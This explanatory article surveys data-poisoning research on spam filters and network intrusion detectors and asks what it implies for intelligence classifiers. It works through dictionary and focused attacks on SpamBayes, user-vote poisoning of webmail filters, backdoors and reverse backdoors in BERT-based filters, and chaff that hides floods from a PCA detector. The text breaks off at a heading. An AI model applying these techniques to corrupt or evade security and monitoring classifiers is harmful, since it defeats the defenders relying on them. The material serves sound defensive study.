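# What spam-filter and intrusion-detector poisoning teaches about intelligence classifiers retrained on intercepted traffic

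## What does it mean for a classifier to learn from its opponent's data?

A classifier is a computer model that sorts items into classes. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and an intrusion detector sorts network traffic into attacks and ordinary use. A learning program usually derives the sorting rule from a collection of past items. In security work, some of those items come from the people the classifier is meant to catch, as when a filter learns from spam that spammers wrote. Since the mid-2000s, computer scientists have studied how such opponents can corrupt a model through its training data, which they call poisoning. Their early work dealt with computer worms, spam and network traffic. An intelligence service that retrains a classifier on intercepted communications is in a similar position to the owner of a spam filter, because the people it watches write the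 messages, but it is harder to say how far the similarity goes.

### Features, labels and mistakes

A learning program works on features, which are measurable properties of an item. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) mentions several ways to turn an email into features. A program can record whether each word occurs, compare how often it occurs with its frequency in ordinary language, or count short runs of characters. The simplest method, recording which words occur, turns a message into a long row of ones and zeros and discards the order of the words.

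A label is the class that a person, a rule or the model itself assigns to a training example, commonly 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner has some way of getting the true label. That assumption is fairly safe for email, because most recipients can tell spam at a glance, but much less safe when the labeller has to guess what the writer meant.

Write each training example as a pair (x, y), with x for the features and y for the label. Training then amounts to a search through a set of possible rules for the rule f that makes this total as small as possible:

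Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

The first term adds up a penalty ℓ for every example that f gets wrong. The second, ρ, penalises complicated rules to keep f from memorising the examples, and λ sets the balance between the two. The sum includes every example, regardless of who wrote it.

The resulting classifier can flag a harmless item (a false positive) or miss a harmful or relevant one (a false negative). Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, points out that a missed spam causes slight irritation while a lost legitimate message can be critical. For one calculation he treats a false positive as about ten times as serious, but he stresses that only the end user really knows the ratio. Some filters, such as SpamBayes, the open-source filter that the Berkeley researchers attacked, also have an "unsure" label between spam and "ham" (legitimate mail).

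### Why security models need retraining

Most learning methods assume that future items will come from the same distribution as the training items. Barreno and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption, and Fawcett describes two reasons it fails for spam.

One reason a spam filter becomes less accurate is that the topics of spam change. The words "nigeria" and "assistance" were not strong signs of spam until fraudsters began offering strangers a share of a Nigerian bank account. In April 2003 spammers advertised packs of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", and most of that campaign's vocabulary soon lost its predictive value. Such changes would have made a filter less accurate even if spammers had never tried to evade it.

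Spammers adapt their messages to filters. When filters began to look for "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra", put bogus HTML tags in the middle of words, and padded their messages with common English words that the recipient would hardly notice. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) describes how, in 2005, spammers began to put the whole advertisement inside an image, where a text filter could not read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and defenders turned to classifiers that used visual features.

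*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) lists surveillance and counter-terrorism alongside spam among the fields where a classifier can degrade quickly after deployment, as the adversary learns to defeat it. The paper also explains that ordinary methods for drifting data are not enough, because they allow the source of the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier. A spammer's next message depends on what the current filter blocks.

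So the operators collect new examples, label them, and retrain the model every week or month, or continuously. Biggio and Roli count frequent retraining among the standard reactive defences, and it is a sensible one against disguise. But it also gives the opponent a regular opportunity to write part of the next model's training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes the same problem in detectors that guard industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors because the readings of a working plant drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is gathering training data, so that a real attack later goes unnoticed.

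### Evasion and poisoning

A spammer who writes "v.ia.g.ra" to get past a filter is using evasion, which means altering an item so that an unchanged model misjudges it. In poisoning, the opponent changes the model itself by influencing the data on which the defender trains it. The damage appears later, when the retrained model judges other items, possibly ones the opponent never touched.

The difference shows in the problem that each attacker has to solve. The evader faces a fixed model and looks for changes to one message that will carry it through. Dalvi and colleagues attach a cost to every change, and their adversary gives up when the changes cost more than getting through is worth, since spam that has become unreadable sells nothing. For poisoning, Biggio and Roli set out two problems, one nested inside the other. Let T be the clean training data, P the examples that the attacker adds,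 and V some clean examples on which to measure the damage. The attacker chooses P to make the loss

L(V, w)

as large as possible, where w stands for the settings of the model that the defender obtains by training in the ordinary way, that is, by minimising the loss on T and P together. The attacker therefore has to anticipate the outcome of somebody else's training run. That is harder to compute, and a perfect calculation needs knowledge that few real attackers have. On the other hand a poisoning message need not sell anything. An email that consists of nothing but useful words for the filter to learn wrongly is a failure as an advertisement, and the poisoner can afford that.

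The same message can evade a filter and alter what the filter later learns. Fawcett describes spam padded with ordinary English words, and this padding may get the message past the filter on the day it arrives. If the recipient then marks it as spam and the filter retrains on it, the filter learns to associate those words with spam, whether or not the sender intended this.

### The contamination assumption

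Much of the spam research starts from the assumptions that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) made about how much influence an attacker can reasonably have over training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, they imagine an organisation that runs SpamBayes for many users, trains it on everyone's incoming mail, and retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly. Their contamination assumption is that the attacker can send emails that the victim will use for training. They limit the attacker by assuming that he controls the body of a message but not its headers (the technical lines about sender and route), and that attack mail always enters the training set with the label "spam".

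This attacker can only send mail. Nelson and colleagues do not say so explicitly, but this implies that the attacker cannot edit messages already in the training set or change the labels on other people's mail. NIST defines data poisoning more broadly, to include modifying existing examples as well as inserting new ones. It calls an attacker's lack of control over labels a "label limit", and attacks that work under that limit clean-label poisoning. The spam researchers thus chose a fairly weak attacker, and they acknowledge that attack mail that entered training as legitimate could enable more powerful attacks that put spam in the inbox.

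Attack mail can poison a filter only if it reaches the training set, so Nelson and colleagues examine three common ways of choosing training mail to see whether each would let it in.

If the victim retrains on all mail, everything the attacker sends becomes training data. Some users had other reasons to avoid training on everything. Meyer (2004) advised against it in *Question about training via the web interface*, a reply on the SpamBayes mailing list, but conceded that nobody had tested the alternatives enough to be conclusive.

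Labelling the training set by hand, however carefully, does not protect the filter from this attack. The attack mail is spam, so a person will correctly label it as spam, and the attacker relies on that label to make the filter connect the words in the message with spam.

If the victim retrains only on the filter's mistakes, an attack message must fool the current filter as well as damage the next one. Meyer (2006), in *Training Question*, gave SpamBayes users similar advice, which was to train on messages that the filter had got wrong or marked unsure. Nelson and colleagues claim only that an attacker may be able to design mail that does both. This is plausible, because a message full of ordinary words also tends to slip past a word-based filter, but it is weaker than their claims about the other two policies. They also leave aside a user who looks through the training data and throws out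 whatever seems odd.

### The Berkeley taxonomy

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three axes, and later work still uses their terms.

*Influence* separates causative attacks, in which the attacker affects the training data, from exploratory attacks, which look for weaknesses in an existing model. Biggio and Roli treat these terms as other names for poisoning and evasion. A spammer who swaps a suspicious word for a rarer synonym is making an exploratory attack. Barreno and colleagues give an example of a causative one. A spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless-looking message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two are identical to a filter that records only which words occur. If the filter trains on the harmless one as legitimate mail, the sales pitch has a good chance of getting through. This attack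 depends on a "legitimate" label, so it falls outside what Nelson and colleagues allow their attacker.

*Security violation* is the kind of error the attacker wants. An integrity attack produces false negatives, as with the watch advertisement. An availability attack produces false positives, so people lose things they should have received. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a firm competing for a contract sends the customer spam containing the names of its rivals, their products and their employees. After the customer's filter trains on this spam, the rivals' bids look like spam to it.

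*Specificity* runs from targeted to indiscriminate. The attack on the rival bids is targeted, because the firm cares about a handful of messages and would prefer the customer to notice nothing else. A spammer attacks indiscriminately when he fills emails with general vocabulary so that the filter blocks legitimate mail of every sort, perhaps hoping that users will give up and switch it off. Barreno and colleagues regard every axis as a spectrum, especially this one.

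The axes are independent, so there are eight combinations, some of them odd. An exploratory availability attack, for example, needs no contact with the training data. A spammer can forge the victim's address as the sender of a large campaign, and the victim then has to dig through the bounced messages and angry replies.

The terms "integrity" and "availability" have different meanings in the older and newer literature. For Barreno and colleagues, integrity attacks cause false negatives and availability attacks cause false positives. NIST calls poisoning an availability attack if it degrades a model across the board, and an integrity violation if it targets a few chosen items. The attack on the rival bids is an availability attack in Barreno's scheme and would be an integrity violation in NIST's. Naming the error, false positive or false negative, avoids the confusion.

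### An invented example: two pools of intercepted messages

In this invented example, an intelligence service uses a classifier to sort intercepted messages into "pass to an analyst" and "set aside", and retrains it every month. A false positive is a harmless message that takes up an analyst's time, and a false negative is a relevant message that nobody reads. The service will probably fear false negatives more, whereas in email filtering false positives are usually worse.

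The service's general training pool holds 100,000 messages from many sources, and one watched network writes 2% of them. The service uses a separate training pool of 1,000 messages to model that network's traffic, and the network writes 90% of those.

| Pool | Messages | Written by the watched network | Attacker's share (ν) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| The network's own traffic | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |

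The attacker's share, ν, is the fraction of the training data in a stated pool that the opponent writes. The pool must be stated because the share can differ greatly between pools. The network writes fewer than half as many messages in the small pool as in the general one, but its share of the small pool is 45 times as large. The share is also an upper limit on how much of the data is poisoned. The real amount may be far lower, because people under surveillance still arrange lifts and complain about their landlords, and most of what they write will not be meant to influence a classifier.

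Barreno and colleagues focus on attackers who control some but not all of the training data, and ask how much influence an attacker needs to defeat the learner. If the attacker has arbitrary control over all the training data, they find it difficult to see how the learner could learn anything useful, although they hold that some strategies can still make the attacker's task harder. The service's general pool is far from that extreme, but its small pool is close to it.

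## How can spam ruin the filter that learns from it?

The attacker in the Berkeley experiments can only send mail that the victim's filter will learn as spam. That is enough to make SpamBayes block legitimate mail because of how the filter turns word counts into a verdict, a calculation simple enough to do by hand. According to Nelson and colleagues, BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use the same algorithm and differ mainly in how they split a message into pieces, although SpamAssassin also relies on other tests.

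### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes cuts the header and body of each message into tokens, most of which are words. For every token w it needs four counts from the training set: the number of spam messages (N_S), the number of ham messages (N_H), and the number of each that contain w, written N_S(w) and N_H(w). The raw spam score of the token is

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / [N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w)]

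If the training set holds equal numbers of spam and ham messages, the score is the fraction of messages containing w that were spam. It ranges from 0, for a word that has appeared only in ham, to 1, for a word that has appeared only in spam. Repeating a word within one message does not change the score.

The raw score is unreliable for a word that the filter has seen only once or twice, since a single spam message gives a new word a score of 1. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a prior guess x:

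f(w) = [s / (s + N(w))]·x + [N(w) / (s + N(w))]·P(w)

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets the weight of the guess. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the guess counts as much as one message. A word that appears in one spam message and nowhere else then scores 0.75, while a word that appears in hundreds of messages keeps almost exactly its raw score.

To classify a new message, SpamBayes uses at most 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores using Fisher's method, a standard statistical procedure for pooling separate pieces of evidence, once for the evidence that the message is spam and once for the evidence that it is ham. The result is a number between 0 and 1 that is near 1 if only the evidence for spam is strong, near 0 if only the evidence for ham is strong, and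 near 0.5 if the two are about equal. By default, the filter labels a message ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9, and unsure in between. The calculation treats tokens as independent, so it ignores word order and context.

### What 101 messages do to the scores

In an invented example, a training set contains 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and an attacker adds 101 messages, or 1% of the enlarged set, all labeled as spam. The table shows the attack's effect on four words, using smoothing parameters x = 0.5 and s = 1.

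| Word | Ham messages with it | Spam messages with it | Raw score | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, in the attack | 500 | 50, then 151 | 0.09, then 0.23 | 0.09, then 0.23 |
| Rare, in the attack | 5 | 0, then 101 | 0, then 0.95 | 0.08, then 0.95 |
| New to the filter, in the attack | 0 | 0, then 101 | none, then 1 | 0.50, then 0.995 |
| Common, left out of the attack | 500 | 50, then 50 | 0.091, then 0.089 | 0.092, then 0.090 |

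The common word's second score, for example, is 5,000 × 151 divided by (5,000 × 151 + 5,101 × 500), or 0.23. At that score the word still counts in a message's favour, because so many ham messages contain it. The attacker would have to send 500 messages to raise the common word's score to 0.5, but only about five to do the same for the rare word.

These changes add up over a whole message. Suppose that SpamBayes finds ten informative words in a legitimate email, six of them like the common word and four like the rare one. Before the attack the email scores 0.0002 and goes to the inbox. Afterwards it scores 0.72, which is unsure. An email with three common and seven rare words would score 0.99, and the filter would call it spam. (A real email has a somewhat better chance, because the tokens in its header also count and the attacker does not control headers.)

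Rare words are the easiest to corrupt because the filter has seen them in only a handful of legitimate messages, which a handful of spam messages can outweigh. Rare words such as surnames, product names and trade jargon are also the ones that distinguish one correspondence from another.

### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues derive their attacks from two properties of this arithmetic. Adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising one word's score can never lower a message's score. Adding words therefore never hurts the attacker. If he knows nothing about the victim's mail, his best attack message contains every possible word, and a dictionary is a practical approximation.

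They tested this on a public collection of 92,189 emails. The organisers of a 2005 research competition had built it by adding spam to mail from the energy company Enron. The filter trained on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and then classified messages it had not seen. One version of the attack used the 98,568 words in the Aspell spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most common words in postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. A third simulated the ideal attack, which would use every possible word.

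With 101 attack messages making up 1% of the training set, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of the ham. The ideal attack soon caused it to classify all ham as spam. The Aspell version used a longer word list than the Usenet one but did less damage, because dictionaries leave out the slang and misspellings people use in email. All three attacks had only a marginal effect on how the filter treated spam. Nelson and colleagues conclude that when attack messages make up 1% of the training set, most users would gain nothing from using the filter.

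The 1% figure counts messages, and the attack messages are very long. Nelson and colleagues report that with 204 attack messages, or 2% of the total, the Usenet attack contains about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. These figures imply that an ordinary message in the collection has just under 300 tokens and that an attack message is more than 300 times as long. The attacker supplies 2% of the training messages but about 86% of the tokens. SpamBayes counts only how many messages contain a word, so adding more words to a message does not weaken the effect of any of them. The experiment therefore shows that the attacker needs few messages, but he must get a great deal of text into the training set, and a defender who checked message sizes would notice it at once. Nelson and colleagues reply that an attacker could adjust his messages to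 evade a size check, but they did not test this.

### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to stop one particular message can send much shorter emails, because they need to contain only the words of that message. In the paper's formal model, the dictionary attack is the best choice for an attacker who has no idea what the next email will contain, and the focused attack is the most compact choice for one who knows exactly what it will contain. Most real attackers would have partial knowledge.

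To measure how much an attacker needs to know about an email to block it, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets. The simulated attacker guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability and put the guessed words into 300 messages, each with the header of a real spam email. The victim's training set held 5,000 messages, half of them spam, so the attack added 6% to it. (The paper prints 16%, which does not fit its own figures.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

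An attacker who misses 70% of the words still succeeds so often because the words he misses barely weaken the attack. Nelson and colleagues plotted the scores of individual tokens before and after the attack, and the plots show the same pattern as the table above. The scores of words in the attack rose steeply, while the scores of words the attacker had failed to guess fell only slightly.

Twenty targets from one collection are too small a sample to put much weight on the exact percentages. The focused attack needed a larger share of the messages than the dictionary attack did, but its messages can be short and it leaves the victim's other mail unaffected. The victim may never learn that anything is missing. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (2017) applies the idea to online elections, where an attacker could train a voter's spam filter to suppress emails from the voting system. Unlike ordinary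 attempts to disrupt an election website, this attack is not easy to detect. Automated emails would also be easy to target, because they tend to follow a template and the attacker can read a copy in advance.

### Two defences

The first defence in the Berkeley paper, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each candidate message before the filter learns from it. The defender draws 20 messages from the training pool, trains one filter on those 20 and another on the same 20 plus the candidate, and tests both on 50 other messages. The defender does this five times with fresh samples and rejects the candidate if, on average, adding it causes too many extra errors. Small training samples help because one message among 21 can affect the filter enough for the defender to notice.

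Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, repeating each version 15 times. Every dictionary message reduced the number of ham messages the filter correctly recognised by at least 6.8 on average, out of roughly 25 in the test sample. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a cut-off between the two figures caught every attack message and flagged no ordinary spam. They call these experiments preliminary, and the gap is not very wide, given that a single ordinary spam message could stop the filter from recognising four ham messages.

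RONI failed against focused attacks because it measures how much a training message worsens the filter's classification of mail the defender already has. A focused attack targets one email that has not arrived yet, so larger samples would not fix the problem.

The second defence leaves the training data alone and moves the thresholds. Nelson and colleagues reasoned that a dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so that the two might still be separable if the filter drew its lines in different places. The defender trains a filter on half of the data and scores the other half. For any possible threshold t, let N_S,<(t) be the number of spam messages that score below it and N_H,>(t) the number of ham messages that score above it. These are the two kinds of mistake that a single cut at t would make, and

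g(t) = N_S,<(t) / [N_S,<(t) + N_H,>(t)]

is the proportion of the mistakes that are missed spam. The defender places the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95 (or, in a second version, 0.10 and 0.90), and calls everything in between unsure.

In the test, with 10,000 training messages, the filter classified no ham as spam at any strength of attack, and only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also classified almost all the spam as unsure, even when the attack made up just 1% of the inbox. The user loses no mail but has to pick the unsure ham out of nearly all the spam, which is the filter's job. The arithmetic suggests that the two groups mix because spam already scores close to 1 and has little room to rise, while ham scores climb towards it, fastest for ham with many rare words. The attack brings the two groups' scores closer together, and no choice of thresholds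 can undo that.

### The dispute of 2006

Two years before the Berkeley paper, people in the spam-filter business were arguing about whether anyone could poison this kind of filter, which they called Bayesian. Graham-Cumming collected their claims in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* in February 2006. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other types of filter, said poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said the tricks were very common in spam but had little or no success. Graham-Cumming noticed that opinions seemed to depend on what the speaker was selling. He had an interest too, as a member of the POPFile project, which made another Bayesian filter.

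In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, who had done most to popularise these filters, made a good argument that they would be hard to evade. To get spam through, he wrote, a spammer would need the words that are especially innocent for one recipient, such as the names of friends or the terms of a profession, and he has no way of finding them out. The argument is much weaker against the dictionary attack, because the poisoner can include every word without knowing which ones matter, and training on the message corrupts the filter's scores for those words along with the rest.

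Most of the experiments Graham-Cumming found were about getting spam delivered, but one from 2004 was about false positives. Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University in Canada, added common English words to the spam with which they trained and tested a filter. In one test the proportion of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%, so the proportion of ham among them doubled. In a second test it fell from 94% to 84%. In a 2005 experiment by Lowd and Meek, retraining defeated every attack they tried, even when the retraining data contained poison, but those attacks were all attempts to get spam past the filter. Retraining doesn't remedy an attack that aims at false positives, because the damage happens during retraining.

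Graham-Cumming ran an experiment in which mail labelled as spam caused a filter to miss other spam. The filter retrained on every message, using its own verdicts as labels. He fed it spam messages whose bodies each contained a different random eight-letter word. Each message raised the spam count without containing the usual spam words, so those words became weaker evidence of spam. SpamBayes's formula allows the same dilution in theory. A word in 500 of 5,000 spam messages and 50 of 5,000 ham messages scores 0.91, but after 50,000 one-word spams it would score 0.48. In the experiment, though, the effect was small. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, and a defender could stop the attack by deleting rarely seen words from the database. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning is "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

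Five months later he helped to publish an attack on his own project's filter, POPFile, that took far less effort. Unlike SpamBayes, POPFile counted every repetition of a word. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) added the word "one" a thousand times to a spam message that POPFile had caught. The word was almost neutral, with a score of 0.536 for ham against 0.464 for spam. Each repetition multiplied the odds in favour of ham by only 1.15, but a thousand repetitions multiplied them by about 10 to the power of 62, and the message went through.

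The user would then naturally correct the filter, which turns evasion into poisoning. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three such messages, one stuffed with "thanks", one with "next" and one with "end". POPFile accepted all three as ham. After they marked all three as spam, it also blocked a harmless note from a correspondent who said thanks for the mail and promised to look at it next week. They had picked the three words to suit that note, and they report only this one case. Still, the case demonstrates an attack that Nelson and colleagues later mentioned only as a possibility, one that works even on a user who retrains only on mistakes.

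Guillion and Graham-Cumming proposed two easy remedies: capping the number of times a word counts in one message, or ignoring words that score close to 0.5. SpamBayes already ignored repetitions and near-neutral words, so this attack would not have worked on it.

### What spammers did

When the Berkeley paper appeared in 2008, Justin Mason, one of the three researchers behind the Dalhousie report, forwarded it to the SpamBayes mailing list. In his message, *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) called the attack very similar to the 2004 attack and said he had not seen spammers use it since then. He also wondered how big the attack messages had to be, and suggested that the filter might learn from only a limited number of tokens per message. He thought RONI might be worth adding anyway. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he intuitively did something like RONI when he trained a filter by hand.

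Mason's observation is evidence about the dictionary attack, which would have been hard to overlook. It is weaker evidence about the focused attack, because a victim who never receives a message seldom knows to complain. Ordinary spammers also have little reason to use either attack, because they earn money when people see their advertisements. Blocking legitimate mail earns them nothing unless so much of it disappears that the victim switches the filter off.

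Spammers had a more direct way to influence training on the large webmail services, because users supply the labels there. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) described how this worked at Google in 2007. Gmail kept a running reputation score for every source of mail, such as a sending address or domain, and immediately labelled mail from sources with very low scores as spam. It calculated the scores from its own automatic verdicts and from users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". The same clicks were a main source of training data for the system that learned new filtering rules. Google received rather few of them, since many users never clicked at all and hardly anyone looked through the spam folder for mistakes. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) also calls user feedback vital to filters like those of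 Yahoo! Mail and Gmail, and notes that most users provide very little of it. When honest users report so little, a small number of dishonest reports can affect what the filter learns.

Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of voting data from a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using networks of hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own mail. The votes caused the provider to record spam as legitimate and take longer to block the machines sending it. By looking for groups of accounts that behaved alike, the researchers identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The study's abstract does not name the provider. People often cite the study as evidence about Yahoo, which is a reasonable guess because two of the four researchers, Dasgupta and Weinberger, had worked at Yahoo!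 Research in 2009.

Google saw the same behaviour years later. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to skew the Gmail filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as not spam. He counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He advises defenders to limit how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, to compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and not to launch a model that fails on a fixed set of curated examples.

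These two accounts show that people do poison real filters on purpose, but not how well it works. Bursztein reports attempts but gives no figure for any harm to Gmail's accuracy, and the number of hijacked accounts in the 2011 study measures the spammers' effort rather than their success. In both cases the spammers attacked by mislabeling messages, which the attacker in the Berkeley experiments cannot do. Webmail gave them a button for labeling messages, which a person whose messages an intelligence service intercepts does not have.

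### Filters that no longer count words

Newer filters use neural networks, which read words in sequence and in context instead of scoring each one separately. A network can learn a backdoor, a response to a chosen trigger that leaves its other behaviour normal. Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023), in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, built one into an email filter. They appended a fixed quotation to a tenth of the spam in the training set and relabelled those messages as ham. Between 99% and 100% of spam carrying the quotation then got through, compared with 12% to 25% without the backdoor, depending on the quotation. Accuracy on ordinary mail stayed at about 98%. The attacker here is a supplier who trains the model and hands it over. He has far more power than someone who can only send mail, so the result is weak evidence about retraining on an opponent's messages.

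*SpamDam* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes much closer to that situation. Li and colleagues trained a filter for text messages by adapting BERT, a Google language model already trained on large amounts of general text. Most of their spam examples came from complaints about spam posted on Twitter or the Chinese network Weibo, which yielded 76,577 different messages from 60,941 accounts. Anyone can post a false complaint, so an attacker can add examples to the "spam" class but has little influence on the harmless class, much like the attacker in the SpamBayes experiments. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker controls up to a few hundred accounts, so they treat 5% of the spam examples as the practical limit on what he can add.

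In Li and colleagues' first attack, the attacker reports random harmless tweets as spam. At 5% poison, the filter caught 97.9% of spam instead of 99.5%, and its false positive rate fell slightly, from 7.5% to 6.8%. Even at 45% poison the false positive rate was 6.3%, and it jumped to 26% only when poison made up half of the spam examples. This is much better than SpamBayes, which lost 36% of ham at 1% poison, but the two experiments differ in more than the type of filter. A tweet contains a few dozen words, while a Usenet attack message contains 90,000. Li and colleagues also limited their model's input to 80 tokens, so a dictionary message would lose nearly all its content before training. This is in effect the limit on tokens per message that Mason had suggested, and it would also weaken the dictionary attack on a word-counting filter. We can't tell from these experiments how much of the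 remaining robustness comes from the language model's use of context.

The second attack worked much better. The attacker inserts a brand name, such as "google", at a random place in harmless tweets and reports them as spam, so that the filter learns to block harmless messages that mention the brand. Li and colleagues call this a reverse backdoor because an ordinary backdoor lets harmful content through. With 1% of the spam examples poisoned, the filter blocked up to 54% of harmless tweets containing the brand name, while its overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. When more than 15% were poisoned, it tended to block all such tweets.

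In a third version, the attacker inserts the brand name into real spam, so the labels are correct, as in the Berkeley attacks. Li and colleagues again report high success rates within the practical limit of 5%, with an even smaller effect on overall accuracy. This is essentially the focused attack with a single word. Although BERT does not keep a score for each word, training still links a name to a class if the name appears often in that class and rarely in the other. Li and colleagues suggest using a list of brand names to clean the reports before training. This defence works only for names the defender has thought of.

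These success rates need a serious caveat, because the filter was too likely to label messages as spam even before anyone had poisoned it. Its training set contained far more spam than harmless messages. It flagged 70.8% of the harmless messages in a balanced test set, where most of the added harmless examples were tweets. For the second attack, Li and colleagues inserted the brand name only into tweets that the clean filter had already accepted, which removes much of the problem. They describe no such selection for the test tweets in the third attack, so some of its apparent success may come from the filter's original bias. They also trained a version on balanced data that flagged only 0.7% of harmless messages in the balanced test, but they used the biased version in the poisoning experiments.

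An operator can also use a language model without training it on spam. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 written instructions and 200 messages to sort. It classified 89.5% of them correctly, compared with 97% for their balanced BERT filter. A poisoner can't exploit retraining in such a system unless the operator later adjusts the model on incoming messages. The operator would have a reason to do that, because a fixed filter misses more spam as spam changes. When Li and colleagues trained a model on a standard collection of text messages from 2012, it caught 99% of the spam in that collection but less than 80% of the spam that people reported between 2018 and 2023.

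## How can a network detector be taught to treat an attack as normal?

In the SpamBayes experiments, the attacker could add only to the "spam" class, because people label spam correctly. But many intrusion detectors use no labels. An anomaly detector builds a model of normal activity from recent traffic and flags whatever departs from it. When the operator retrains it, any traffic that raised no alarm counts as normal. An attacker can therefore add traffic to the "normal" class as long as it raises no alarm.

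*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) showed how to exploit this in a detector that guards an internet backbone. Several of the SpamBayes researchers worked on it. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) described the attack more fully and proposed a defence.

### The detector

A backbone is the set of high-capacity links that joins a network's main sites. Traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another forms a flow, which may cross several links. A denial-of-service attack floods a victim with more traffic than it can handle, so one flow suddenly grows. Operators can easily measure the total traffic on each link but not the traffic in each flow, and the larger flow may be hard to pick out on a busy link.

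Nelson's doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), credits the detector to Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, who proposed it in 2004. The detector uses only the total traffic on each link. The researchers tested it on Abilene, an American research backbone with 12 sites and 15 connections between them. Abilene has 54 links when each direction is counted separately and every site is given an entry link and an exit link. Traffic is measured every five minutes, so a week of training data is a table with 2,016 rows, one for each measurement, and 54 columns, one for each link.

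Each row is a point in a space of 54 dimensions, but the points do not scatter in every direction. Traffic on many links rises and falls together, and a few large flows account for most of the movement. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard method for finding the directions in which data varies most. Write yₜ for the row at time t and μ for the average row. The first direction is the line v, of length 1, for which this sum is largest:

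Σₜ (v · (yₜ − μ))²

PCA then removes the variation along v and repeats the search, and on Abilene four directions were enough to capture most of the variation. The detector treats these four as normal and splits every new measurement into two parts:

yₜ − μ = nₜ + rₜ

Here nₜ is the part that the four normal directions account for, and rₜ, the residual, is the rest. The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of rₜ exceeds a threshold Q, which depends on how large the residuals usually are. The researchers assume that, because traffic patterns drift, the operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's data, after removing any measurements that raised an alarm.

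### Why extra traffic hides a flood

During the training week, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the flow he plans to flood later. PCA squares every distance from the average, so one measurement 10 units away counts as much as 100 measurements 1 unit away. The chaff's effect therefore depends on how much it fluctuates, and a steady stream would change only the average.

Suppose traffic varies in five unrelated directions, one of which is the attacker's target flow. The detector treats the four directions with the largest variance as normal. The attacker adds a stream of 5 units to the target flow, switching it on and off at random so that it runs half the time. This increases the flow's variance by 5²/4, or 6.25.

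| Direction | Variance on clean data | Variance with chaff |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 (normal) | 100 (normal) |
| Second | 36 (normal) | 36 (normal) |
| Third | 16 (normal) | 16 (normal) |
| Fourth | 9 (normal) | 9 (abnormal) |
| Target flow | 4 (abnormal) | 10.25 (normal) |

Before the chaff, a flood of 20 units in the target flow leaves a residual of 20. With an alarm threshold of 10, the flood triggers the alarm, but the 5 units of chaff rarely would. After retraining, the target flow is one of the four normal directions, so the flood leaves no residual, and neither would a flood of 200. The direction it replaced now counts as abnormal, so harmless variation there can cause false alarms.

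Real flows share links, so their directions overlap and the normal directions turn gradually towards the target instead of swapping places. If φ is the angle between the flood's direction and the space of normal directions, a flood of size δ leaves a residual of δ sin φ, so the largest flood that goes undetected is √Q / sin φ. This is √Q at 90 degrees and 2√Q at 30 degrees.

In this example, counting more directions as normal so that none drops out would not help, because a fifth normal direction would have let the target flow through from the start. Rubinstein and colleagues report that simply adding normal directions gave no useful protection against their attacks.

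The timing of the chaff matters too. In the example, chaff sent at random raised the target flow's variance from 4 to 10.25. Chaff with the same spread that rose and fell exactly with the flow would have raised it to 20.25, because their swings reinforce each other. A method called Add-More-If-Bigger uses this effect. At each moment, the attacker compares the traffic on the entry link with a reference level, usually the average. If traffic is above that level, he raises the excess to a power θ and sends that much chaff. Otherwise he sends none.

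### The Abilene experiments

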